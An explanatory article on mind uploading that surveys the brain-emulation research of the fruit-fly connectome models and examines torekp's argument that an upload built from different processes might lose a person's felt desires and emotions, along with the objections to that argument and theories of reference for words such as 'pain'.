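# Mind uploading and the preservation of felt desire and emotion

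## What mind uploading is and what it might keep

Mind uploading is a hypothetical process in which a computer takes over the work of a person's brain, so that the person's memories, character and thinking continue in the machine. Nobody yet knows how to upload a human being. Philosophers discuss the idea partly because some engineers are working towards it, and partly because taking it seriously means deciding which features of a person must carry over. An upload might remember the person's childhood and ask for their usual breakfast, but it is harder to say whether it would want the breakfast as the original person did, or feel anything at all.

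### Three proposed routes

Most people picture uploading as scanning and copying a brain. Chalmers's *Mind Uploading* (2014) describes one version in which technicians freeze a brain, examine it layer by layer, record where the neurons lie and how they connect, and load the result into a computer model of how neurons behave. This destroys the original brain. A harmless scan would need an imaging method fine enough to follow activity at single synapses, the contacts through which neurons signal, and Chalmers saw no prospect of one soon. The scan could also come long after death. Nectome, an American company, works on preserving brains with chemical fixatives and cold so that some later technology might read them. Ámbito's *¿Es posible transferir la mente humana a una computadora para siempre?* describes the technique, which preserved the fine structure of rabbit and pig brains in a 2015 study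 but cannot keep a brain working or restart one.

Gradual replacement starts with a living person. In the version Chalmers calls nanotransfer, a tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to reproduce that neuron's responses and connections, and takes its place. This is repeated for each neuron until a computer does all the processing. Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind, since the person can remain conscious throughout.

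The remaining route is reconstruction from records. With no intact brain to copy, the builders work from what the person left behind. Chalmers' list includes medical data, genetic material, recordings, writings and the testimony of acquaintances. The records may include brain scans, but many people leave only evidence of what they said and did. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might still reconstruct a good deal, because human brains are similar enough to narrow the possibilities.

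### Same behaviour, same algorithm, same physical process

The three routes aim to keep different things, as two pocket calculators can illustrate. A user asks both for 23 × 14. One adds up fourteen 23s. The other uses long multiplication, adding 23 × 4 = 92 and 23 × 10 = 230. Both display 322. They have the same *behaviour*, meaning that they give the same outputs for the same inputs, but they use different *algorithms*, the steps that lead from input to output.

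The long-multiplication calculator could also be built out of brass gears. It would pass through 92 and 230 on the way to 322, as the electronic one does, but with turning wheels instead of switching transistors. The two machines would share an algorithm but differ in their *physical process*. Two electronic calculators off the same production line share the same answers, algorithm and physical process.

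These comparisons depend on what the observer chooses to count. If response time counts as part of the output, an observer can detect repeated addition because it is slower on large numbers. Algorithms can also be described at different levels of detail. The brass and electronic machines take the same steps when an engineer describes them as "multiply by the units, multiply by the tens, add", but they may do the adding quite differently. Anyone claiming that two systems run the same algorithm therefore has to specify the level of detail. For a brain, possible levels include whole regions, single neurons, parts of neurons and molecules.

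Chalmers imagines an ideal upload as a computer with one element for each neuron, where every element duplicates its neuron's input-output behaviour and activity passes through the same stages as in the brain. He calls such a system a functional isomorph of the original. It runs the brain's algorithm at the level of neurons, but an element may produce its output by steps that no living cell takes. Chalmers contrasts this upload with an imaginary teletransporter that rebuilds a person molecule for molecule, and so preserves the physical organisation as well.

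Scanning and gradual replacement both aim to reproduce the algorithm the original brain runs, at least down to the level of neurons. Someone who reconstructs a person from behaviour has to infer that algorithm, like an engineer trying to work out a calculator's method from a list of its answers, when different methods can give the same answer.

### Emulation and simulation

Brain researchers draw a similar distinction between simulation and emulation, terms that casual writers often swap. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows the distinction in Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 technical roadmap for the field. A *simulation* matches a system's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, without necessarily reproducing the internal causes behind them. An *emulation* matches the outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics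 at a chosen level of biophysical detail. If the target is the electronic long-multiplication calculator, the repeated-addition machine is a simulation of it and the brass machine is an emulation.

The difference between simulation and emulation matters in unfamiliar situations. A simulation may match its target on every case the builders checked and then fail on a new one, as a language model trained on someone's diary may invent a memory that isn't in the diary. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* compares a weather simulation with a program that emulates the Nintendo 64 games console. The weather simulation works for next week but drifts away from the real weather over longer periods, because its approximations are coarser than the atmosphere. The emulator recreates the logic of the console's processor, memory and graphics hardware, so a game runs on a laptop as it did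 on the original machine, even in situations nobody tested.

Zanichelli and colleagues grade brain models on seven dimensions: accuracy of the connections, share of neurons included, variety of cell types, ability to change through learning, detail within each neuron, chemical modulation and time resolution. They reserve "whole brain" for models with at least 90% of the neurons in the target brain. They also set minimum requirements for an emulation, but stress that a model can meet them and still match the animal poorly. They exclude consciousness and the preservation of personality from their scope. An engineer could therefore show that a model is an emulation in their sense without showing whether it feels anything.

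### Felt character, desire and emotion

*Felt character* is what an experience is like for the one who has it, such as the sting of a burn or the taste of coffee. Chalmers uses a phrase common among philosophers, that there is "something it is like" to see, hear, feel and think. An outside observer can measure what a burn does to skin, nerves and behaviour, but only the person with the burn feels the sting directly.

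A *desire* inclines someone towards a thing or an outcome. A thirsty person notices taps and bottles, finds it hard to concentrate, and drinks when the chance comes. Desires often involve a felt pull as well, but not always. People still want to finish a degree while they are thinking about the dishes, for example. An *emotion* such as fear usually combines a judgement about the situation, changes in the body, a readiness to act and a feeling. Both desire and emotion have a part that other people can observe and a part that they cannot, and a copy might preserve only the observable part.

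Chalmers splits the question "will I survive uploading?" into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be the same person. How desire and emotion feel belongs with the first question, but showing that the upload is conscious would not show that these feelings are preserved. A conscious upload could have a thirst that feels nothing like the original's.

Much of the debate is over *functionalism*, the view that a mental state's type depends on what the state does. Functionalists identify thirst by its causal role, meaning that lack of water causes it, it drives the search for a drink, and drinking ends it. Any process that fills that role in a creature is that creature's thirst, whether the process runs in neurons or in silicon. Biological theorists reply that consciousness is essentially biological, so no computer could have it. Chalmers leans towards the functionalists. He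 grants that nobody can explain how silicon could give rise to experience, but points out that nobody can explain how neurons do it either, and he knows of no difference in principle that would favour neurons.

NDTV's *Could Machines Become Conscious?* quotes the Oxford philosopher Stephen Law, who illustrates the functionalist intuition by comparing an artificial neuron to a replacement carburettor. The carburettor can be made of anything as long as it mixes petrol and air and delivers them to the engine. In Law's example, the brain's architecture stays the same and only the parts change, as when a calculator's transistors are replaced with gears but it still uses long multiplication. Replacing long multiplication with repeated addition is a more drastic change, and functionalists can disagree about whether the two calculators are equivalent. They are equivalent if a state's causal role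 covers only inputs and outputs, but not if it also covers the intermediate steps. If the steps do count, a mind with the same behaviour but a different internal construction might have different mental states.

### How far the work has got

Nobody has emulated a human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that, as of September 2025, the largest piece of human brain imaged finely enough to show synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, less than a millionth of the whole brain. Human checkers had fully corrected the tracings of 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells identified in it. A map of the whole brain at comparable detail would need at least 2 zettabytes (2 billion terabytes) of storage. Research groups have run simulations close to human scale on large computer clusters, but these were feasibility tests with simplified neurons, not copies of anyone's brain.

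Researchers have made more progress mapping how neurons are wired than recording their activity. No team had recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. Even in *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons, recordings reached only about half. Most models also omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how neurons respond. So the best evidence about emulation comes from small animals, and since 2024 mainly from the fruit fly.

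### The fruit-fly models

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a *connectome*, a full wiring diagram, of an adult female fruit fly's brain. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. To make such a map, researchers slice a brain into sections tens of nanometres thick, photograph each with an electron microscope, use software to trace the nerve fibres from section to section, and correct the software's errors by hand. The map records which cells touch and how many times, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how learning changes it (*Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?*, Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026).

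Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, turned the FlyWire data into a running model of 127,400 neurons. They treated every neuron as a "leaky integrate-and-fire" unit, which accumulates incoming signals, loses charge over time, and fires when its voltage reaches a threshold. Two equations govern a neuron's voltage *v* and its synaptic input *g*:

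d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*rest)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

The resting voltage *V*rest is −52 millivolts. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches the threshold of −45 millivolts, then returns to −52. The constants *T* (20 milliseconds) and *τ* (5 milliseconds) set how fast the voltage and the input fade. When an excitatory neuron fires, it raises *g* in each neuron downstream in proportion to the number of synapses between them, and an inhibitory neuron lowers it in the same way. Shiu and colleagues adjusted only the effect of one synapse themselves. They took the other electrical constants from earlier studies and used the same values for every neuron.

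Shiu and colleagues tested the model on feeding. A fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons at 100 signals per second, MN9 fired in every run. After they shuffled the connection strengths at random, it fired in only one run out of 100, which is good evidence that the result depended on the fly's actual wiring. They then used light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies, one type at a time. The model had predicted that 11 types would trigger the movement, and 10 of them did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 had one.

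Of the 164 predictions that could be checked, 91% agreed with experiment. Excluding the light-activation screen, where "no effect" was an easy guess because most cell types did nothing, the figure was 84%. Futurism reported 95% and described it as accuracy in predicting the fly's motor behaviour. That figure may come from the screen alone, where 101 of 106 predictions were correct.

The model did badly with inhibitory neurons because every simulated neuron is silent until something excites it, so an inhibitory neuron has nothing to suppress. It also did badly with a cell type that probably signals through neuropeptides, which are small protein-like molecules. Shiu and colleagues list what they left out, including the shapes of neurons, direct electrical junctions between cells, long-range neuropeptides and the animal's internal state. A real fly feeds differently when it is hungry, but the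 model doesn't include hunger, which is the closest thing to a desire in this experiment.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu now works, connected his model to a virtual body. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the chief executive, Andregg (2026), called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". The percentage appears to come from the 2024 paper. If so, it measures the accuracy of predictions about neurons and proboscis movements in a model that had no body, so it cannot show how faithfully the virtual fly behaves. Andregg acknowledged that nobody had scanned the fly's body and that the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories.

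Two days later, Eon Systems published a fuller account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). According to this account, events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons in a brain model of about 140,000 neurons. After the model runs for 15 milliseconds, software reads a handful of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body (a real fly has more than 1,000) and converts their activity into instructions such as "turn" or "groom". Controllers that other software had already trained to imitate fly movements then carry out the instructions. The team chose many of the links between brain and body by hand, and described the visual system's activity as "somewhat decorative" because it barely affected what the fly did.

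Preserving Hope objected that the brain model contributes much less than a viewer would assume. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart to a spinal cord, turn commands into steps, and Eon simulated none of them. A three-line script (groom if dusty, feed at sugar, otherwise walk) could have produced much the same video. Andregg replied that uploading comes in degrees. Preserving Hope answered that, by that standard, any brain model with some real anatomy is a partial upload, including Shiu's model before Eon used it.

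Other virtual flies support the objection. A team at the Janelia research campus in Virginia had already built one that walks and flies realistically under the control of an artificial network. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* explains that the team trained the network to mimic recorded movements, without needing the fly's own wiring. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers showed that a network based on a nematode worm's connectome could drive a digital fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reported. As with the two calculators, a video of a walking fly shows its behaviour but not whether a fly's wiring, a worm's wiring or no animal's wiring produced it. Eon is fairly candid about this in its technical post and does not claim to have proved that structure alone is enough to recover everything a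 fly does.

A better map, the connectome of a male fly's whole central nervous system by Janelia, Google and a Cambridge group, arrived on 3 September 2026. Virtual Fly Brain's *The first complete map of a male fly's entire central nervous system* (2026) describes it as covering the brain, both optic lobes and, unlike the FlyWire map, the ventral nerve cord. *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (Leong, 2026) reports over 166,000 neurons and roughly 125 million synaptic connections. The New Indian Express' *Scientists map 300 million connections in fruit fly brain* reports more than twice as many synapses, perhaps because the two figures count different things.

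Within days programmers had connected simulations of the male fly's wiring to video games. Alex Wormuth's version of the shooting game *Doom* is the best documented. PlayGround.ru's *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM* reports that each frame becomes 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the model's light-sensing cells, and that software translates the resulting activity into moving, turning and shooting. When the player's character takes damage, a pulse goes to two dopamine neurons and alters nearly 4,200 connections in the model's memory centre. Wormuth says there is no evidence yet that the model learns to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests for conditioned learning. Gizmodo (2026) noted that in another developer's *Super Mario 64* version, Mario kept bumping into walls.

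Some people online worried that the virtual flies were suffering. In the commentary *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) said that nobody had uploaded a fly and that the virtual fly brains were not conscious. Most of the demonstrations whose code he could find do not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The developer of the one that plays *Beat Saber*, a rhythm game, admitted that it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of its visual input. Other projects place a flexible trained controller on top of the connectome or train the connectome's own connections for the task. In both cases, the trained parts could produce the behaviour with almost any wiring underneath.

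Mineault's other reason is that the map is incomplete. A connectome contains the number of synapses between two neurons, but not their exact strength or delay, nor the cells' electrical properties, so modellers have to guess these values, borrow them or fit them to data. His case against uploading is strong, but it bears less directly on consciousness, where Andregg's position is that nobody knows what the fly's experience is. The missing values would also matter more in a person than in a fly. Mineault points out that flies are wired much alike and their wiring drives most of what they do, whereas a great deal in the mammalian cortex depends on learning. A human connectome without the synaptic strengths set by a lifetime of learning could lack much of what gave the person their particular desires and fears.

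## The argument that replacing felt desire and emotion complicates uploading

An upload that lacked a person's particular desires and fears might behave noticeably differently from the person, for example by leaving a favourite dish uneaten. A problem would be harder to notice in an upload that behaved exactly as the person did but through different inner processes. Three posts on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, argue that such an upload might have lost something the person cared about. The first, *Gasoline Gal looks under the hood (post 1 of 3)*, is a short story. *The language of desire (post 2 of 3)*, by torekp (2015), discusses how desires come to be about particular things, and *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)*, by the same author, applies the story to minds.

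### The car with the wrong engine

Galaxy, nicknamed Gasoline Gal, wants to buy a 2018 Chevrolet from Fuller Chen. On the test drive, the car accelerates hard but makes almost no noise. Fuller has replaced the engine with a fuel cell, which generates electricity from hydrogen without explosions in cylinders. He tells her the car performs at least as well as one with a conventional engine.

Gal wants an internal combustion engine. Fuller offers to make the car roar and vibrate as if it had one, and says she should buy it if she can't tell the difference from the driver's seat. She rejects this test and insists on looking under the hood. She grew up working on engines in her father's repair shop, and she loves engines. She tells him her objection is "not about the materials" but about the internal processes. The next day she buys a car with a real engine, which costs slightly more and has slightly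 worse acceleration.

In the last post, torekp explains the story's pun. A car passes the "touring test" if it satisfies a driver who takes it on a tour. A machine passes the Turing test if judges can't tell its conversation from a human's. Both tests examine only outputs, whereas Gal cares about what happens between the pedal and the wheels.

### Carol's hands

A car feels nothing, so the story can't by itself show that different inner workings matter to a mind. To show that, torekp introduces Carol, who holds her left hand in hot water and her right hand in ice water for a few minutes. She then puts both hands into a bucket of lukewarm water, which feels chilly to her left hand and hot to her right. When asked to guess the water's temperature, she is far off.

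Carol then practises with water at temperatures between 10 and 35 °C. Each time she guesses the temperature with one hand, revises the guess with the other if necessary, and checks a thermometer. Eventually she gets good at it, and can tell with either hand that a bucket at 20 °C is "about 20". When asked, she says that of course the water still feels different to her two hands, but she has learned to correct for the difference.

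For illustration, suppose that the sensation in a hand equals the water's temperature minus the temperature to which the hand has adapted, and that Carol's left hand has adapted to 40 degrees and her right hand to 5.

| | Left hand (from hot water) | Right hand (from ice water) |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted to | 40 | 5 |
| Sensation in 20-degree water | 20 − 40 = −20 | 20 − 5 = +15 |
| Correction Carol learns | add 40 | add 5 |
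| Answer | −20 + 40 = 20 | 15 + 5 = 20 |

Before she practises, Carol might treat both hands as if they had adapted to an ordinary 30 degrees. She would then estimate 10 degrees from her left hand (30 − 20) and 45 from her right (30 + 15). Practice gives her a separate correction for each hand, but it doesn't change the sensations, which remain −20 and +15. Across the range she practised on, the left hand's sensations run from −30 to −5 and the right hand's from +5 to +30. Carol can therefore give the same answer with either hand throughout that range, even though the two hands never have the same sensation.

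Real skin doesn't follow such a simple rule, and torekp hasn't run the experiment. The prediction that Carol would improve is based on how people do at similar perceptual tasks. The argument doesn't depend much on the experiment, though. If one person can reach the same correct answer through two sensations that feel different to her, then the answer isn't enough to tell which sensation led to it.

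### States that a person notices

Carol's chilly and hot sensations are what torekp calls *subjectively identified aspects of perception*. These are internal states that a person perceives as internal, and that usually, but not always, signal something about the surroundings. The signal isn't fully reliable because, under the invented rule, a sensation of −10 means 30-degree water if the hand has adapted to 40, but 15-degree water if it has adapted to 25.

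Desire and emotion have their own aspects that people identify by how they feel. Thirst usually signals that the body needs water, but a medicine that dries the mouth can make someone feel thirsty when they don't need to drink. Dread usually signals danger, but a person with a phobia of spiders feels it in front of a harmless one. In both cases, the person can recognise that the feeling is misleading and still have it.

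Many philosophers would call the felt qualities of such states *qualia*. According to torekp, some use the word in nearly the sense intended here, but others attach further assumptions to it, so a new term avoids needless disputes.

The third post suggests three reasons why evolution might produce creatures that sense their own internal states, even though survival depends on facts about the world. A brain that tracks both may simply be easier to build. Telling sensations apart from facts may also help a creature correct illusions, as Carol does. Or some internal states, such as pain and erotic love, may be extremely good indicators and promoters of survival or reproduction. torekp offers no evidence for choosing between these guesses, but they explain why torekp suspects that any well-designed intelligent being would have some states of this kind. On that view, an upload with an unfamiliar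 design would probably feel something, and the worry is that its feelings would be strange.

### The argument in steps

The third post is informal and never numbers its steps, but the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Different inner states can support the same performance.
2. People value some of their inner states for themselves, as well as for the performance those states support.
3. People's words for these states, and their desires about them, refer to the processes that actually drive the related behaviour in human beings.
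4. A mind built on radically different processes would have radically different inner states, even if it behaved the same way.
5. An upload could therefore behave just like a person and lack the inner states that she values.
6. Losing her familiar perceptual states would matter to her, and losing those of desire and emotion would matter much more.
7. She might therefore reasonably refuse the change, and might reasonably doubt that the survivor is her.

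Carol's case supports premise 1 well. To support premise 2, that people value inner states for their own sake, torekp quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't value beautiful pictures on a screen in a closed room that nobody ever saw, because everything he values involves people and their experiences somewhere. As torekp notes, this doesn't mean Yudkowsky endorses the rest of the argument.

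*The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It* supports the same premise with a stranger case. Suppose you are about to become a *zombie*, an imaginary creature that has no experiences, and a devil threatens to replace that zombie later with a different but indistinguishable one. The paper predicts that you won't care and won't want to spend your remaining conscious hours trying to prevent the swap. It presents this as an illustration of how people think about a good life, not as a proof. The case is good evidence that people care about having experiences, but weaker evidence that they care about having the kind they are used to, since someone could dread becoming a zombie without minding if coffee tasted different.

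Premise 3, about what words and desires refer to, rests on a causal theory of reference, which holds that a concept is about whatever caused the person to form it. The theory is meant to explain how Gal can love engines rather than anything that moves a car equally well. Likewise, a person's attachment to elation would be to the process that has produced her elation all her life.

Premise 4, that radically different processes bring radically different inner states, is the weakest, and neither story establishes it. Gal's two cars have different processes but no feelings. Carol has two different feelings, but the same kind of nerves produced both, and in the invented example both follow the same rule with different numbers. Her case shows that different feelings can lead to the same behaviour, but not that a different construction would lead to different feelings, which torekp asserts without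 argument.

Torekp's later wording is more cautious. In a September 2016 comment on *Not all theories of consciousness are created equal*, a LessWrong discussion about whether uploads would be conscious, torekp wrote that we would have "no idea" what such beings' experience was like. This claim is easier to defend, and it may be enough for the argument, because a person can hesitate to upload simply because nobody can tell her whether the upload's love would feel different.

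The last step, from a loss to a doubt about survival, is also open to question. People who lose their sense of smell after an illness lose a whole category of experiences, and nobody concludes that they have died. A person could accept that she would survive radical reconstruction and still refuse it because she thinks it would make her life worse. Doubting survival seems reasonable only if a great deal changes at once, though torekp does imagine a change to all the senses and then to desire and emotion too. torekp also says only that the person might doubt that the survivor was her, or even human, "in any sense meaningful to her".

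### Replaceable but not idle

Torekp argues that a part can matter to how a system works even if something else could replace it. A fuel cell can do the work of a car's engine, but if the engine is removed and not replaced, the car stops, and if the replacement doesn't fit, the car runs badly or not at all. By the same reasoning, even if something else could estimate temperature for Carol, it doesn't follow that her chilly sensation plays no part in how she estimates it now.

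The same is true of Carol, using the invented numbers. If her left hand goes numb, there is no −20 to correct, and she can't judge the temperature with that hand. If a surgeon gives the left hand the right hand's sensation of +15 but leaves the learned correction alone, Carol still adds 40 and judges the lukewarm water to be 55 degrees. To get back to 20, the surgeon also has to change the correction from adding 40 to adding 5. A replacement can work, but only if other parts of the system change to suit it, as they had to when Fuller replaced the engine with a fuel cell.

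On torekp's account, felt states play a functional role in the mind, so engineers can't leave them out without affecting anything else. They would have to design a replacement that does the same work, and the replacement may have a felt character of its own.

### Why desire and emotion matter more than perception

According to torekp, a person might reasonably "balk" at new perceptual states and "balk much harder" if desire and emotion changed as well. The post gives no separate argument for this difference. One possible reason is that states such as pain and erotic love may be unusually good at promoting survival or reproduction, which torekp notes could explain why people value some of their inner states so highly.

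Another likely reason is that people mostly use perceptual sensations to find something out. Once Carol knows that the water is at 20 degrees, she can forget which sensation she learned it from. Love is different, because a parent who gets up at night for a crying baby may want to love the baby as well as see it fed. An upload that got up just as promptly, but was moved by a state no human has ever felt, would do everything the baby needed, yet the parent might still think that something important had been lost.

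Philosophers sometimes imagine *spectrum inversion*, in which two people behave alike but one sees red where the other sees green. Many people might not care about that possibility, but a commenter on *Not all theories of consciousness are created equal* says that everyone should care about an inversion of pain and pleasure. If such an inversion were possible, an upload could pull its hand from a flame and complain convincingly of pain while feeling pleasure, and it could eat a good dinner while in agony. Philosophers disagree about whether a state that drives a creature away from harm could feel pleasant, but few people about to be uploaded would be indifferent to the answer.

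However, the line between perception and emotion isn't sharp. Pain is both a perception of damage and a powerful motive to stop whatever is causing it. The sound of a particular voice can matter to someone as much as any emotion. So the ranking is a tendency, with exceptions on both sides.

### Algorithms, not materials

Gal would presumably accept an engine cast from an unusual metal, as long as fuel still exploded in its cylinders, and this limits the argument a good deal. In the comments under the third post, torekp leans heavily towards the view that information processes are what matters in a mind, and says this is why Gal doesn't care about the metal. Torekp uses "information processes" to mean algorithms, not just the overall relation between inputs and outputs. A silicon brain that runs the original brain's algorithms is like an engine in a new metal, while an upload that gets the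 same outputs by other steps is like the fuel cell.

An emulation of Carol, for example, would register −20 from the left hand, add 40, and report 20, as she does. A different program could read a thermometer in the bucket and report 20 at once. Anyone who checked only the reports would find no difference.

For torekp, then, the worry mostly does not apply to whole brain emulation. In the 2016 comments on *Not all theories of consciousness are created equal*, torekp frames the issue as "algorithms or functions?" If designers copy the human algorithms that turn sensory inputs into thoughts, the right kind of experiences "would seem to be guaranteed", but not if they find new ways to compute roughly the same outputs. The danger lies mainly in reconstructing people from records, and torekp expects that machines will be able to imitate particular people before anyone can emulate a brain.

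Another participant in that discussion doubted the guarantee. Torekp had defended it by arguing that people's experiences cause their thoughts about those experiences, so copying the algorithms behind the thoughts must also copy those behind the experiences. The critic replied that this works only if nothing except experience can cause such thoughts, and that an engineer can always explain a computer's thoughts as information processing without mentioning experience. Torekp answered, "Mentioning something is not a prerequisite for having it." The critic accepted that a description can add up to experience without using the word, but said that torekp was treating a possibility as a necessity.

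The critic seems right about the logic. Copying the algorithm guarantees the experience only if experience depends on the algorithm alone, and torekp believes that because of separate thought experiments in which artificial parts gradually replace a person's neurons. Torekp was convinced by these but added, "Maybe I shouldn't be." Someone who thinks experience depends on living tissue will also worry about a faithful emulation, for reasons unrelated to Gal.

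Even someone who agrees with torekp has to specify the level of detail at which the algorithms must match. A commenter on Gal's story asked whether a fuel cell isn't really a hydrogen burner, and so a kind of internal combustion engine. The two are alike if described loosely as devices that combine fuel with oxygen to move a car, but not if the description includes explosions that push pistons. The third post refers to "radically different" processes without defining how different that is.

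An emulation that starts out faithful might also not stay that way. In the discussion of another LessWrong post, *When is a mind me*, a commenter points to optimising compilers, programs that rewrite other programs to run faster while giving the same results. For example, if a calculator program always multiplies 23 by 14, a compiler may work out the answer in advance and store 322, so that the program no longer calculates the intermediate results 92 and 230. The commenter worries that something similar could happen to an upload when its operators move it to a newer processor, and that nobody can be sure which of these changes would preserve consciousness. The upload would behave as before, so its behaviour would not show whether consciousness had been lost.

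### Does the argument depend on dualism?

One reader of the third post suspected that the argument implicitly assumed *dualism*, the view that the mind is separate from the physical body. The reader thought unease about uploading almost always comes from dualism or from worries about continuity. Torekp replied that "subjective" can simply mean "in your head", which is consistent with there being objective facts about it. Gal's engine is a fair illustration, because the driver can't see it from her seat, but it is an ordinary physical object that any mechanic can inspect.

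The claim about words doesn't require dualism either. *Semantics for Dualists*, a philosophical blog post, describes materialists who hold that words for feelings denote physical states, even though nobody could work out from the physical facts alone how those states feel. The post rejects this position because it would mean that no amount of physical information could tell us what our words for feelings denote. But it notes that some dualists could accept a causal theory of reference. A person can therefore agree with torekp about how words get their meaning and take either side on dualism.

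The reader then refined the complaint, saying that Torekp didn't hold dualism but had let dualist intuitions slip in. As evidence, the reader cited the question of why evolution didn't just build organisms that know the objective facts. The reader argued that no system can do that, because everything a system registers about the world reaches it through changes inside itself. A light circuit, for example, responds only to whether current can flow, not directly to the position of its switch. Another commenter made a similar point about Carol, who reads the thermometer through visual sensations and so has no purely objective route to the temperature.

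Torekp agreed with the point about the thermometer, and explained that the example used hands only because the subjective part is so easy to pick out in their case. This concession barely weakens the argument, which compares two ways of learning the temperature through inner states and doesn't depend on there being a way without them. If anything, the objection makes the proposed change more alarming, because replacing a person's inner states would then affect everything she knows about the world.

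The light circuit example also shows why the words "subjectively identified" matter. Unlike Carol, the circuit doesn't notice its internal state or tell it apart from the position of the switch. If every internal state counted as an experience, the argument would lead to the absurd conclusion that rewiring a lamp changes what the lamp experiences.

Once the charge of dualism is set aside, the two sides are fairly close. The reader also values the computations that brain cells carry out, and would be satisfied to find basically equivalent computations running on logic gates. The reader grants that Carol may decide for herself whether the survivor is her, but still has two objections. First, the reader directly denies premise 4, and won't accept that a being that behaves like us lacks feelings like ours because it is built in a radically different way. Second, the reader thinks it would be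 wrong to deny that such a being is a person, meaning someone whose stated thoughts, feelings and preferences deserve moral consideration. Torekp can accept the second point, because an upload could deserve full moral consideration and still be a poor way for Carol to carry on her own life.

### Should a sensation count as an output?

Another commenter on the third post asked whether the chilly sensation in Carol's left hand shouldn't be part of the behaviour to match. The commenter wrote that someone whose job was to disguise a fuel cell as an engine would surely feel obliged to include it. This may be the most instructive of the objections, but the thread contains no reply from torekp.

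Carol's two hands match only because torekp counts a single output, the temperature she names. In a longer interview, she would also say that the water feels chilly to one hand and hot to the other, and an upload that copied all of her behaviour would have to say this too. Matching all of a person's behaviour, including everything she would ever say about her feelings, is therefore much harder than matching her performance on a task, and a builder might have to copy much of her inner organisation to do it.

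But a machine could give all of Carol's answers through the wrong process. Suppose it measures the water at 20 degrees and keeps a record of the earlier buckets, at 40 and 5. It announces "20", along with "chilly" for the hand whose earlier bucket was warmer than 20 and "hot" for the other. It never forms anything like her −20 or +15. It resembles the loudspeaker and vibrating parts that Fuller offers. If outputs include only what Carol says and does, matching them doesn't ensure that the sensation is there.

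The commenter may have meant that the sensation itself is the output, not just the report of it. In that case a perfect match would preserve Carol's feelings by definition. But to check for a match, the builders would have to look inside the system, and they would need a theory of which internal processes involve feeling chilly. This is very close to what Gal demands.

The objection does expose a flaw in the comparison with cars, which torekp had said would hold only "along a narrow dimension". Gal is separate from her car's engine, so Fuller can give her every sensation of driving with an engine when there is none. A mind has no separate driver, and the engine in torekp's comparison stands for Carol's sensation, which is the thing she is aware of. If an upload kept every feeling and changed only processes that nobody feels, the uploaded person might still object, as Gal does, but to something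 she could never notice. Carol's complaint about losing her feelings is stronger because the change would affect what her life was like for her.

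## What words such as "pain" and "desire" refer to

Carol's attachment to her own elation is a reason against uploading only if "elation" refers to something that an upload could lack. Torekp assumes that it refers to the human process behind the behaviour. A reader of *On desiring subjective states (post 3 of 3)* complained that the middle post of the series, which was meant to support this assumption, was vague. Torekp agreed that it did little more than link to work on the causal theory of reference, and wondered whether the stories of Gal and Carol made the case better. The choice of theory matters because rival theories of reference lead to different conclusions about the same upload.

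### The causal theory

On an older view, speakers associate a word with a description, and the word refers to whatever fits that description best. The description for "water" might be "the clear, drinkable liquid in rivers and rain". In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam objected that people often refer to things they describe wrongly. Someone who believes absurd stories about Napoleon has false beliefs about Napoleon, even if the stories happen to be true of somebody else.

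Michael Devitt sets out their alternative in *Reference* (1998), an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Someone first names a substance by pointing at samples of it, an act called a dubbing. The name then covers everything with the same sort of internal structure as the samples, which for gold means having the atomic number 79. Other people pick up the name in conversation and pass it on. They can refer to the substance without knowing its structure or remembering who taught them the word, as long as a chain of such exchanges connects them to the dubbing.

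Putnam's best-known example is water. He imagined a planet called Twin Earth, where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but has a different chemical make-up, which he called XYZ. People on Earth learned the word "water" from samples of H₂O, so XYZ isn't water. That was already true in 1750, when no chemist could have told the two liquids apart.

People also learned the word "pain" from samples, nearly all of them human. If "pain" works like "water", it refers to the inner process those samples share, and a machine that winces because of some other process is not in pain, just as XYZ is not water. torekp's argument depends on this conclusion.

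The samples used to fix a word's reference share more than one thing. Michael and MacLeod (2013), in *Applying the Causal Theory of Reference to Intentional Concepts*, point out that someone who names a tiger by pointing at it is also pointing at a member of a wider genus and at a mammal. Similarly, a person in pain is a sample of activity in living nerve cells, of an algorithm that those cells carry out, and of a state that makes people pull away and complain. If "pain" refers to the activity in living cells, no upload feels pain. If it refers to the algorithm, an emulation can feel pain but a radical reconstruction can't. If it refers to any state with the same causes and effects, both can. Torekp favours the algorithm, but that choice doesn't follow from the causal theory alone.

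Some causal theorists accept that speakers need at least a rough description of what they are naming. With water, the description might be "the stuff this liquid is made of". With pain, it would probably mention how the thing feels, and Kripke thought this made a great difference.

### Why pain might not work like water

Kripke compared pain with heat. Heat is the motion of molecules, and it usually produces a certain sensation in people. The sensation doesn't always match the heat, as when lukewarm water feels hot to Carol's chilled right hand. Pain and the sensation of pain can't differ in this way, because a state is pain if and only if it feels like pain.

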